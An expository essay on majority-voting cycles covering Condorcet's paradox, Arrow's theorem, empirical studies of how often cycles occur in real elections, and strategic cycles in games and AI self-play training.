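Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, describes a likely cycle in the US Congress of the 1950s. Adam Clayton Powell, who represented Harlem, regularly proposed amendments to ban racial discrimination in the use of federal funds. One of them concerned a bill to give the states money for education. Three groups, none of which had a majority, ranked the possible outcomes roughly like this:

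| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Northern Democrats** | Aid with the ban | Aid without it | No aid |
| **Southern Democrats** | Aid without the ban | No aid | Aid with it |
| **Republicans** | No aid | Aid with the ban | Aid without it |

These are Condorcet's three rankings. Congress votes on an amendment before it votes on the bill, so with these preferences the ban passes and the amended bill then fails, even though a majority prefers the original bill to no aid. The rankings are a reconstruction, however. The political scientist William Riker claimed to have found several historical cycles, including this one, and Gerry Mackie has disputed many of them.

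### Any pattern of majorities can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. The proof shows how to build the electorate one pair of options at a time.

Two added voters can make A beat B. The first ranks A first, B second and the remaining options below them in any order. The second ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, then A, then B. Both prefer A to B, so A gains a margin of 2. They disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Adding two such voters for each pair of options produces every majority in the pattern.

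To produce the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the recipe adds voters with the rankings ABC and CAB for the first pair, BCA and ABC for the second, and CAB and BCA for the third. These are Condorcet's three voters, each counted twice.

An election could produce the same results as the first pairwise table, with the five players as candidates. Twenty voters are enough, two for each of the ten pairs, and each contest would end 11 to 9. For example, the two voters who make E beat B could rank the candidates E-B-A-C-D and D-C-A-E-B.

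The recipe uses n(n − 1) voters for n options, but Miller cites a 1959 proof that n + 2 voters are always enough. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* credits Paul Erdős and Leo Moser with showing that the number needed grows only in proportion to n/log n. Because this number still grows with n, a committee of fixed size can't produce every pattern once there are enough options.

McGarvey's theorem shows only that these patterns are possible. Researchers have found few clear cycles in real elections.

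### When majorities cannot form a cycle

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur if an odd number of voters all judge the options along the same line, such as from left to right or from cheap to expensive. Each voter has an ideal point on the line and, given two options on the same side of that point, prefers the nearer one. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a voter likes each option rises to one peak and then falls.

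Suppose five members of a club want to spend 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 thousand dollars on a new roof. The median voter wants to spend 30. Any smaller sum loses to 30 because the median voter and the two bigger spenders prefer 30. Any larger sum loses because the median voter and the two smaller spenders prefer 30. The median voter's choice is therefore the Condorcet winner. It beats the average of the five sums, 40, by three votes to two, and it would still win if the biggest spender wanted 900.

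The same argument rules out cycles among the other options. The voters' preferences among any three options are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two, and they can't form a circular triad. A complete table without circular triads also has no cycles of four or more options.

With an even number of voters, ties can make the majority relation intransitive even when the rankings are single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of two voters with the rankings CAB and BCA, which are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A.

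Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the options in Condorcet's three-voter example can't be arranged on a line so that each voter likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. In such an arrangement, the middle option can't be anyone's last choice, but A, B and C are each the last choice of one of the three voters.

Amartya Sen found a weaker condition in 1966, called value restriction, which doesn't require a shared line. A cycle is impossible if every set of three options includes one that no voter ranks last, one that no voter ranks first, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Different sets can meet different conditions. Single-peaked preferences meet the first. The second holds if people who live along a road each want a rubbish dump as far from home as possible, since nobody's first choice among three sites is the middle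 one. The third holds if two candidates are so alike that nobody ranks a very different third candidate between them.

A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least one voter with each of Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, which together put each option first, second and last. If A beats B and B beats C, the sum of the two margins is positive. Each voter who ranks the options ABC adds 2 to this sum, and each voter who ranks them CBA subtracts 2. Voters with any of the other four rankings agree with one majority and disagree with the other, so they add nothing. At least one voter must therefore have the ranking ABC. If C also beats A, the same reasoning shows that at least one voter has the ranking BCA and at least one has CAB.

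An electorate can break all of Sen's conditions and still have no cycle. Miller gives a test for three options and an odd number of voters. The test first removes pairs of voters with opposite rankings, since their votes cancel out. The options form a cycle if and only if the remaining voters between them hold all three of Condorcet's rankings, or all three of the reverse rankings, and no ranking has a majority among them.

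### Why two dimensions remove the guarantee

Black's result depends on there being only one line. Dividing money among three people involves two dimensions, because any two shares determine the third. Miller considers three ways to divide 10 dollars, where each person votes for the larger share:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First division** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Second division** | 4 | 4 | 2 |
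| **Third division** | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The second division beats the first with the votes of persons 1 and 2, the third beats the second with the votes of persons 2 and 3, and the first beats the third with the votes of persons 1 and 3. No division can be a Condorcet winner, because two people can always gain by taking money from the third person.

Cycles also arise when the voters are less selfish. Suppose three councillors are deciding how much to change the budgets for schools and roads, in millions of dollars. Councillor 1 wants no change (0, 0), councillor 2 wants 10 more for schools (10, 0), and councillor 3 wants 10 more for roads (0, 10). Each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own ideal on a graph.

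Every proposal can lose to another. If a proposal isn't on the straight line between two councillors' ideals, the nearest point on that line is closer to both ideals, so both councillors will vote for that point instead. The three lines form a triangle, so no proposal can be on all of them at once.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that the exceptions, where some proposal is unbeaten, are rare. With an odd number of voters, such a proposal normally has to be one voter's ideal, and the other voters have to form pairs who want to change it in exactly opposite directions. If one of those voters comes to want a slightly different direction, that pair no longer balances.

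McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when voting involves several dimensions, the cycles can generally be expected to include almost every possible proposal. A chain of majority votes can then lead from almost any proposal to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. In the chain below for the three councillors, each proposal beats the one above it because it is closer to two of the three ideals.

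| Proposal (schools, roads) | Distance from 1's ideal | Distance from 2's ideal | Distance from 3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| (14, 14) | 19.8 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

After four votes, the council has increased spending by 28 million dollars, although no councillor wanted an increase of more than 10 million. All three prefer the first proposal to the last. Each vote moves the proposal across the line joining two councillors' ideal points, to just short of its mirror image. The new proposal is slightly closer to both of their ideals but can be much further from the third councillor's.

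A real chair would find this hard to do. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move proposals towards the centre of the voters' ideals than away from it, so they expect plausible procedures to end near the centre. The chain above also depends on the councillors never looking ahead. If all three anticipated the later votes, (3, 3) would survive to the end.

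The rules of a legislature can also prevent cycles. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers voting on one dimension at a time. The median councillor wants no change to the schools budget, and the same is true for roads, so the result would be (0, 0). That proposal would lose to (5, 5) if the council could change both budgets in a single vote, so it is stable only because of the rules.

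### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example shows a problem with majority voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem is much more general. He considered rules that combine the rankings of any fixed, finite group of voters into one group ranking, and set out five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
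- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the other voters want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two against each other.

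Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, always produces a ranking but fails independence. Suppose three voters rank four candidates ABCD, BACD and BACD, with 4 points for first place and 1 for last. B wins by 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

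A recent proof of Arrow's impossibility theorem is based on the three-voter cycle. D'Antoni (2025), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, developed the proof for rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended it to rankings with ties.

Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps nondictatorship. Call a group of voters decisive for A over B if the rule puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A and everyone else prefers B. A group that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. To see why, let a group that is decisive for A over B rank the options ABC, while everyone else ranks them BCA. The rule puts A above B because the group is decisive, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must also put A above C. Only the group prefers A to C, and by independence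 the order of A and C can't depend on where voters rank B, so the group is decisive for A over C too. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

All the voters together are decisive, by weak Pareto. Now take the smallest decisive group and suppose that it has at least two members. Split it into two parts, and let the voters have Condorcet's rankings:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| **First part of the group** | ABC |
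| **Second part of the group** | CAB |
| **Everyone else** | BCA |

The whole group prefers A to B, so the rule puts A above B. Only the second part prefers C to B, so the rule can't put C above B, or that part would be a smaller decisive group. Only the first part prefers A to C, so the rule can't put A above C for the same reason. That leaves A above B, B at least level with C, and C at least level with A, which is a cycle. The smallest decisive group must therefore be a single voter.

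This voter gets their way even when some of the others agree. Suppose the voter ranks the options ACB and everyone else puts C first, with A and B in either order. The rule puts A above C because the voter is decisive, and C above B because everyone prefers C to B. It therefore puts A above B however the others rank those two, so the voter is a dictator.

Livson and Prokopenko also prove a stronger result. If a rule meets all the conditions except social ordering, it puts every option into one cycle for some set of rankings, so no option can count as first.

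Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, but it doesn't imply that group decisions usually go wrong. If an odd number of voters always have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting can meet the other four conditions.

### Scores instead of rankings

The theorem applies only to rules that start from rankings. If voters grade each option instead, they provide more information, because two people can both prefer A to B while one thinks B is good and the other thinks it's terrible. In this example, the voters' grades imply the same rankings as in Condorcet's example:

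| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Excellent | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| **B** | Good | Excellent | Poor | Good |
| **C** | Poor | Acceptable | Excellent | Acceptable |

If the highest median grade wins, B wins. Each option has one median grade, so the medians can't form a cycle. An option's median also doesn't depend on the grades of other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that, with an odd number of voters, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

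Grading doesn't make the majority cycle disappear, though. Voters 1 and 3 still prefer A to B, and the method overrules them.

The grades must also mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "good" could be another's "excellent", the grades are no more informative than rankings, and a theorem much like Arrow's applies. Sen similarly found that numerical measures of how much people value each option help only if we can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's.

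### Do cycles protect minorities?

Riker argued in 1982 that results like Arrow's make it incoherent to think of democracy as government by the will of the people. Ingham (2013) thinks these results are more troubling for theories that give ordinary citizens a limited role, including Riker's own, than for the view Riker criticized.

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, defends cycles more directly. Pluralist political scientists had argued that democracies are more stable when people are divided in many overlapping ways than when they form two opposed camps. Miller points out that the preference patterns pluralists considered stabilising are essentially those social choice theorists associate with instability.

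Suppose that 60 per cent of voters rank three options ABC and the other 40 per cent rank them CBA. Majority voting produces the ranking ABC, and the minority loses every vote. In Condorcet's example, each voter is on the winning side in two of the three votes. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves that whenever there is a cycle, every voter wins at least one vote and loses at least one. If someone won every vote, the majority's preferences would match that person's ranking, which contains no cycle. If someone lost every vote, the majority's preferences would be the reverse of that person's ranking, which contains no cycle either.

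Losing voters can also use a cycle to break up the winning side. If two of three people vote to split 10 dollars equally between themselves, the third can offer one of them 6 dollars and keep 4. People who expect chances like this have a reason to accept defeat and keep following the rules.

Minorities on different issues can also form a majority together. Suppose that only voter 2 wants a harbour and only voter 3 wants a bridge, so each project loses by two votes to one. If both care more about getting their own project than about stopping the other, they will vote to build both. But a majority could overturn that decision too, because voters 1 and 2 prefer the harbour alone to both projects. Voters 1 and 3 prefer building nothing to building only the harbour, which completes a cycle.

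But everyone can win sometimes without a cycle, as Miller's own 1992 paper shows. If three voters have the rankings ADBC, BDAC and CDBA, the majority ranking is D, B, A, C. D is everyone's second choice and beats each voter's first choice, and each voter wins some of the pairwise votes and loses others. A compromise that most people can accept may protect minorities as well as a cycle does, and it leaves less power to whoever sets the order of votes. If one person always controls that order, a cycle may let them choose the outcome every time, which gives the losers much less reason to expect to win later.

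## How often do majority cycles occur in real elections?

Majority cycles are rare in real elections. If voters ranked three options at random, about 9 per cent of large electorates would have a cycle. About 1 per cent or fewer of public elections with ranked ballots have no Condorcet winner. Surveys covering 253 national elections found only one doubtful case.

### What random rankings predict

With three options, each voter can hold any of six rankings, so three voters have 216 possible combinations. A majority cycle occurs in the 6 combinations where the voters hold Condorcet's rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, and in the 6 where they hold the reverse rankings, one each. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18 (5.6 per cent).

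The probability rises to 8.7 per cent with 101 voters and then barely changes. For a very large electorate, it approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

If a coin toss decided each pair, a triad would be circular 1/4 of the time. The true figure is lower because each voter's ranking is consistent. On average, two-thirds of the voters who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, so if A beats B, it is more likely to beat C.

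More options make a Condorcet winner less likely. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, there was no Condorcet winner in about 8 per cent of cases with three options, 24 per cent with five and 48 per cent with ten.

Random rankings are a poor model of an electorate, because they assume that no option is more popular than any other. If a million voters ranked the options at random, the margin between any two would typically be about 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point. When voters favour some options over others, the margins grow in proportion to the electorate, while the random variation in them grows only with its square root. Cycles should therefore become rarer as electorates grow, unless the voters' underlying preferences form a cycle. In one model that fits real ballots better, voters and candidates are points in space, and the probability of a cycle is 5 per cent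 with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000.

### What real ballots show

The best evidence comes from ranked-choice elections, in which voters rank the candidates. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfer those ballots to the next choice on each, and repeat until someone has a majority. Where officials publish the ballots, anyone can use the rankings to work out who would have won each head-to-head contest. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) does this for several large collections of ballots.

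| Ballots | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| **Scottish councils** | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| **Australian states and cities** | 328 | 0 |
| **Online polls** | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

The online polls are mostly small. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of 33 voters and nine options. With so few voters, some of the polls without one probably lacked a winner because of ties. An earlier count of 10,354 polls from the same service found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

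Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, so *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) looked for a group of candidates, one per seat, who each beat every candidate outside the group. Only 18 of 1,049 elections had no such group.

In many elections, one candidate is the first choice of more than half the voters and is therefore the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) left those elections out of *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. Of the 182 that remained, only one had no Condorcet winner. In two others, the Condorcet winner lost under the ranked-choice rules, which is a separate problem.

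### The two American cycles

The one exception was the 2021 Minneapolis city council election in Ward 2, which had a majority cycle. McCune and McCune (2021) worked out the head-to-head results in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*. In *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, McCune (2023) found a second cycle in a California school board race.

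| Election | Head-to-head result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minneapolis** | Arab beat Gordon | 4,324–4,099 | 225 |
| | Gordon beat Worlobah | 3,708–3,635 | 73 |
| | Worlobah beat Arab | 4,056–4,037 | 19 |
| **Oakland** | Hutchinson beat Resnick | 12,421–12,165 | 256 |
| | Resnick beat Manigo | 12,352–11,753 | 599 |
| | Manigo beat Hutchinson | 11,370–11,322 | 48 |

Worlobah won the Minneapolis seat because the count eliminated Gordon first, which left Worlobah against Arab. If Arab had not stood, Gordon would have won. Todd and Volić find the same two cycles in these elections, but their margins are slightly different. For example, they have Worlobah beating Arab by 15 votes instead of 19.

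Both cycles depend on ballots that ranked only one of the three main candidates. These made up 32 per cent of the ballots in Minneapolis and 30 per cent in Oakland. Among the other ballots, Worlobah beat both of her rivals in Minneapolis, and Manigo beat both of hers in Oakland. Voters who ranked only one of the three expressed a real preference, so there is no good reason to discard their ballots, but we don't know how they would have ranked the other two. In Minneapolis, 822 voters ranked Gordon but neither Arab nor Worlobah. If they had favoured Arab over Worlobah by just 20 votes, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

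Some of those voters may have wanted to rank more candidates, but Minneapolis let them rank only three of the five. McCune notes that the cycle might have disappeared if they could have ranked all five. Oakland's cycle is more convincing because voters there could rank all three official candidates.

### Surveys of 253 national elections

Few countries use ranked ballots in national elections, so *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys. After elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, respondents rated how much they liked each of up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties for equal ratings and unrated parties at the bottom. There were about 424,000 respondents, or roughly 1,700 per election.

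A sample of this size can contain or miss a cycle by chance. To see how much chance mattered, they drew 10,000 new samples for each election from its own respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once.

| | Parliamentary | Presidential |
|---|---|---|
| **Elections** | 212 | 41 |
| **Cycle and no Condorcet winner in the survey** | 0 | 1 |
| **No such cycle in any of the 10,000 resamples** | 198 | 34 |

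The only cycle was in Peru's 2011 presidential election, but 74 per cent of the resamples gave a consistent order. The cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for voter groups the survey had under-represented. None of the 10,000 weighted resamples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97 per cent.

Weighting can also produce cycles, as it did in 11 per cent of resamples for Croatia's 2007 election. Weights were available for only some of the elections. The results changed little when the researchers replaced missing ratings with each party's median rating, or when they separately added a small random amount to every rating to break ties. With the random amounts added, cycles appeared in more than 5 per cent of trials for only four elections.

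An election can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the losers. Barbaro and Kurella found four such cases. Altogether, 5 of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle (0.06 per cent), whereas about 700 would have done so if voters had ranked them at random.

### Why close results rarely produce a cycle

In the 2017 Dutch survey, the left-wing GroenLinks, the centre-left D66 and the conservative VVD came close to a three-way tie. Among 938 respondents, D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks, which made it the Condorcet winner. If D66 kept its lead over GroenLinks, a cycle would require both of the other results to flip.

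Either result could easily flip on its own. Chance typically shifts margins like these by about 26 votes, so D66's lead over the VVD would reverse in nearly three resamples out of ten, and the VVD's lead over GroenLinks in nearly four. If these flips were independent, both would happen together about 11 per cent of the time. But the two leads tend to move in opposite directions, because a respondent who likes the VVD best reduces D66's lead over it and increases its lead over GroenLinks, while one who likes it least does the reverse. Of the six rankings without ties, only GroenLinks–VVD–D66 pushes both results towards a cycle, and just 50 respondents held it.

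Barbaro and Kurella point out that 16 more respondents with this ranking would create the cycle, and that there is almost no chance of drawing 16 of them in a row. This understates the chance of a cycle, because a new sample would also leave out some of the original respondents, and losing one with the opposite ranking moves the result toward a cycle as much as adding one with this ranking. Their resampling test allows for this, and they report that D66's election still has a robust Condorcet winner.

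A similar argument shows why a left–right line can prevent a cycle even if some voters don't follow it. With three options, Left, Centre and Right, and no ties, in any cycle one outer option beats the other, which beats Centre. If Right beats Left and Left beats Centre, adding the two margins, as in the earlier argument about Condorcet's three rankings, shows that more voters must rank the options Right–Left–Centre than Centre–Left–Right.

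The same is true with Left and Right swapped. So if Centre–Left–Right is more common than Right–Left–Centre, and Centre–Right–Left is more common than Left–Right–Centre, there can be no cycle, however narrow the margins. This holds even if thousands of voters rank Centre last. In the Dutch survey, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents ranked D66 last of the three.

Across all the surveys, people tended to give lower ratings to parties further from their own left–right position, and this distance accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. But Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying factors to describe the ratings in 49 per cent of elections, and two in another 34 per cent. Black's guarantee assumes a single dimension, so it doesn't cover most of these elections, yet there were still almost no cycles.

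### Reported cycles and missing winners

Older research gives a higher figure. One summary of 37 studies found 25 cycles in 265 elections of all sizes, or 9.4 per cent. That is close to the prediction for random rankings, but it is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without.

Barbaro and Kurella reviewed earlier work on national elections and found only two likely cycles, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Neither election is in their own data.

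The Danish evidence comes from polls. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reported a cycle in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers in pairs, and a later study by Kurrild-Klitgaard provided the 1994 case. *Condorcet Loser in 2016* (Potthoff and Munger, 2021) used survey ratings of the four main candidates in the American election. Potthoff and Munger concluded that Donald Trump would probably have lost to each of the others head to head, and that there may have been no clear Condorcet winner. But they also thought that the Libertarian candidate, Gary Johnson, might have been the Condorcet winner, so this is weak evidence of a cycle.

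Polls of the Republican primaries that year are just as hard to interpret. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2018), in *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, found a possible cycle among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker in 2015, and suggested that Trump might later have lost to every rival in a one-on-one contest. *Trump Is Not a (Condorcet) Loser!* (2020) rejects the suggestion about Trump, using data collected to reconstruct voters' complete rankings, which ordinary polls don't provide.

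Other results seem to contradict the finding that nearly every election has a Condorcet winner. Desai and Kalandrakis (2022), in *The Core of the Party System*, tested parties in 196 surveys from the same international project and ruled out a Condorcet winner in 113. The published version, by Kalandrakis and Desai (2025), reports a winner in 13.8 per cent of surveys and puts the maximum at 42.3 per cent.

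The gap comes mainly from how the two teams treat indifferent voters. Barbaro and Kurella ignore them when they compare two parties. Desai and Kalandrakis require more than half of all respondents to prefer the winner to each rival, so indifferent voters count against the winner. In the Dutch survey, 342 people preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD, so D66 wins that contest by the usual definition. But 342 is only 36 per cent of the 938 respondents, well short of the majority that Desai and Kalandrakis require.

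So the lack of a winner under that standard isn't evidence of a cycle. Desai and Kalandrakis also looked for undefeated parties, meaning that no more than half of all voters preferred any one rival, and they couldn't rule out such a party in any of the 196 surveys. This isn't strong evidence against cycles either. If many voters are indifferent, three parties can form a cycle in which each beats the next with the support of no more than half of all voters, so all three count as undefeated.

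### Options that never reach the ballot

Surveys and ballots cover only the parties and candidates that stood. By then, parties have chosen their platforms, and many possible candidates have dropped out or never entered. Voters may also rank candidates largely by party, which makes their rankings more orderly than their views on individual policies. The absence of cycles among five parties is therefore weak evidence about whether cycles exist among the many policies a government could adopt.

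Desai and Kalandrakis give an example with five voters and four parties on a two-dimensional map. One party beats the other three, and would still beat them if any parties or voters moved slightly. But a new party at another point on the map would beat it. McKelvey's cycles run through all possible positions, most of which no party holds.

Interviewers also asked about parties after the election, when people may overstate how much they liked the winner. Barbaro and Kurella treated each country as one district, so they couldn't detect cycles among the candidates in a single constituency.

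Cycles should be more likely in legislatures, because members can propose new options and amend old ones. Kurrild-Klitgaard lists several claimed cases, including Riker's reconstruction of the Powell amendment, which the House considered in 1956, another of the Senate's handling of the DePew amendment in 1911, and House cases from 1932 and 1938. Researchers picked these cases because they suspected a cycle, so the cases can't show how often cycles occur.

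Majority cycles are also hard to prove. A cycle among three outcomes involves three comparisons, but Congress makes only two when it votes on an amendment and then on the amended bill. Riker had to infer the third from what he knew about each group, which left his reconstructions open to challenges like Mackie's.

Members can also vote against their real preferences. On Riker's account of the Powell amendment, Republicans preferred school aid with a ban on discrimination to aid without one. If they instead preferred aid without the ban, and voted for the ban so that southern Democrats would help them defeat the bill, the recorded votes would be the same but there would be no cycle. In sincere votes, the original bill would have beaten both the amended bill and no bill.

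## Which games and sports contain cycles, and at what level of skill?

Cycles among strategies are common in games, but there is little good evidence of cycles among players or teams. Scissors always loses to rock, but a person who has just lost with scissors can switch to paper, so cycles among strategies need not produce cycles among players. Researchers at DeepMind have argued that strategic cycles are most common at intermediate skill and become rarer towards the best play. Studies of human chess players found a similar pattern, though some of it would appear by chance. Luck could explain most of the cycles reported in tennis and football.

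### A cycle of poker hands

In Texas hold 'em, each player has two private cards and shares five more with the other players, and the best five-card hand wins. Suppose two players bet everything before any shared cards are dealt. The table gives the approximate chance that the first hand wins, counting a tie as half a win.

| Contest | First hand wins |
|---|---|
| **Pair of twos against ace-eight** | 53% |
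| **Ace-eight against queen-jack of clubs** | 53% |
| **Queen-jack of clubs against pair of twos** | 52% |

These figures are for the twos of clubs and diamonds, the ace of hearts and the eight of spades. Other suits change them slightly.

The twos are ahead of ace-eight because they are already a pair. Ace-eight is ahead of queen-jack because the ace wins if neither hand improves. Like ace-eight, queen-jack can beat the twos by pairing either card, but it also makes more straights and, because both cards are clubs, more flushes. Without flushes, queen-jack and the twos would be almost exactly even.

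If players could choose their hands, whoever chose second would have the advantage, as with the dice. But the cards are dealt at random, so this cycle doesn't make one poker player better or worse against another.

### From strategies to players

Players form a cycle only if they have different habits and stick to them. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) illustrates this with three rock-paper-scissors players. If all three choose each gesture a third of the time, nobody has an edge. Once each favours a different gesture, they form a cycle, which grows stronger as their preferences do.

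The advantage grows slowly at first as players favour one move more heavily. Suppose one player chooses rock half the time, another chooses paper half the time, and each splits the rest evenly between the other two moves. The paper player wins 37.5 per cent of rounds and loses 31.25 per cent, a lead of about 6 percentage points. If both choose their favourite 80 per cent of the time, the lead is 49 points. It reaches 100 only if they never choose anything else.

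A strong player can therefore be hard to exploit even in a game full of strategic cycles. Someone who plays a mixed equilibrium at least breaks even on average against every opponent, so they can't be on the losing side of any cycle. In rock-paper-scissors they only break even, but most games also contain plain mistakes, and a player who avoids them will beat opponents who don't. In chess, both players can see the whole position, so someone with perfect foresight could follow one plan without mixing and still at least break even over two games, one with each colour.

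Real players fall short of this, and some have weaknesses that a particular opponent can exploit. But unlike dice, they can study their losses and change how they play.

### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width at any height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that skill.

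They argue that a game worth playing must reward practice, so better strategies must generally beat worse ones. It must also allow different styles, such as different chess openings, that work well against some opponents and badly against others. Strategies of similar strength can therefore form cycles. There are fewer cycles close to perfect play, where the result depends more on skill and less on style. There are also fewer at the lowest level of skill, because few strategies lose to everything else.

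They also proved that many games contain enormous cycles. If each player can send the other an n-bit message through their moves while both can still win or lose, the game contains 2ⁿ strategies whose results against one another follow any chosen pattern, including a single cycle through all of them. Each strategy has a number, and a shared table lists which strategy should beat which. A player uses the early moves to signal its strategy's number, reads the opponent's number, looks up the result in the table, and then wins or deliberately loses.

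In noughts and crosses, a player can convey about 5.58 bits of information through moves before the result is decided, which is enough to allow any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, a player can convey at least 1,000 bits, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can convey none, because the first move decides the game.

Nobody would play these strategies seriously, since they involve losing games on purpose. The proof shows that huge cycles exist, but Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish the spinning-top shape. They looked for that shape in nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and small versions of Go and Hex.

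For most of these games, the researchers built roughly 1,000 computer players. Some searched many moves ahead, some only a few, and some tried to lose. Random choices made players with the same search depth behave differently. The researchers worked out the results between every pair, found a mixed equilibrium, and put every player it used into a first cluster. They then removed those players and repeated the process with the rest. A perfect ranking gives clusters of one, while rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three, so large clusters indicate a lot of cycling.

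In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middling skill. This pattern didn't appear in several artificial games that the researchers used for comparison. When they added random noise to a game with a true Elo ranking, for example, the clusters grew along the skill scale instead of being largest in the middle. Noise is therefore a less likely explanation for the results, although the pattern could still depend on how the researchers chose the players.

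The StarCraft II result is weaker because its 900 players came from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar, in which later versions learned to beat earlier ones but the earlier ones never learned to defend themselves. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this makes the early versions look as if they were designed to lose, which could explain why the spinning top has a lower half.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

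Cycles are a practical problem for programs that learn by playing against themselves. Suppose a program can play rock, paper, scissors or a fourth move, dynamite, that beats the other three. It starts with rock and looks for anything that beats its latest version. It may find paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, so the program seems to be improving, but after three steps it is back where it started. Because it only has to beat its latest version, it may never find dynamite.

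The usual remedy is to keep a population of old versions and require each new one to beat them all. If the population contains rock and paper, scissors fails because it loses to rock, and only dynamite beats both.

Czarnecki and colleagues proved a more general version for games whose strategies fall into layers, with every strategy in one layer beating everything in the layers below. If the population includes a whole layer, any strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer. A population can therefore guarantee progress if it is large enough to cover the widest layer it has to pass through. In the spinning top, the layers shrink near the top, so progress gets easier there. It also helps to start high up, for example by first training the program to imitate good human players.

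The researchers tested the idea with the players they had already built. They started with a population of the weakest ones and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. If several qualified, they chose the weakest, to make progress as hard as possible. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but populations above a certain size reached the best player in almost every case. The size needed differed between games. A population of one was enough in a game with a perfect Elo ranking, while no population was large enough in an artificial game that was cyclic throughout.

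These simulations chose from a fixed list of players, so they show how cycling can stop but not how well a program would learn. AlphaStar used a similar idea in real training. Its league of opponents included "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others.

### Human chess

Czarnecki's players were all programs, which may not play like people. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) therefore looked for the spinning top in human games. They collected more than a billion records from two chess websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. For Lichess, they analysed a sample of 120,000 games from each month.

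The researchers sorted players into narrow bands by Elo-type rating and treated each band as one competitor. A band's result against another was the average over games between their members, with equal weight for each colour. If two bands had no games in the sample, the researchers used the Elo prediction instead.

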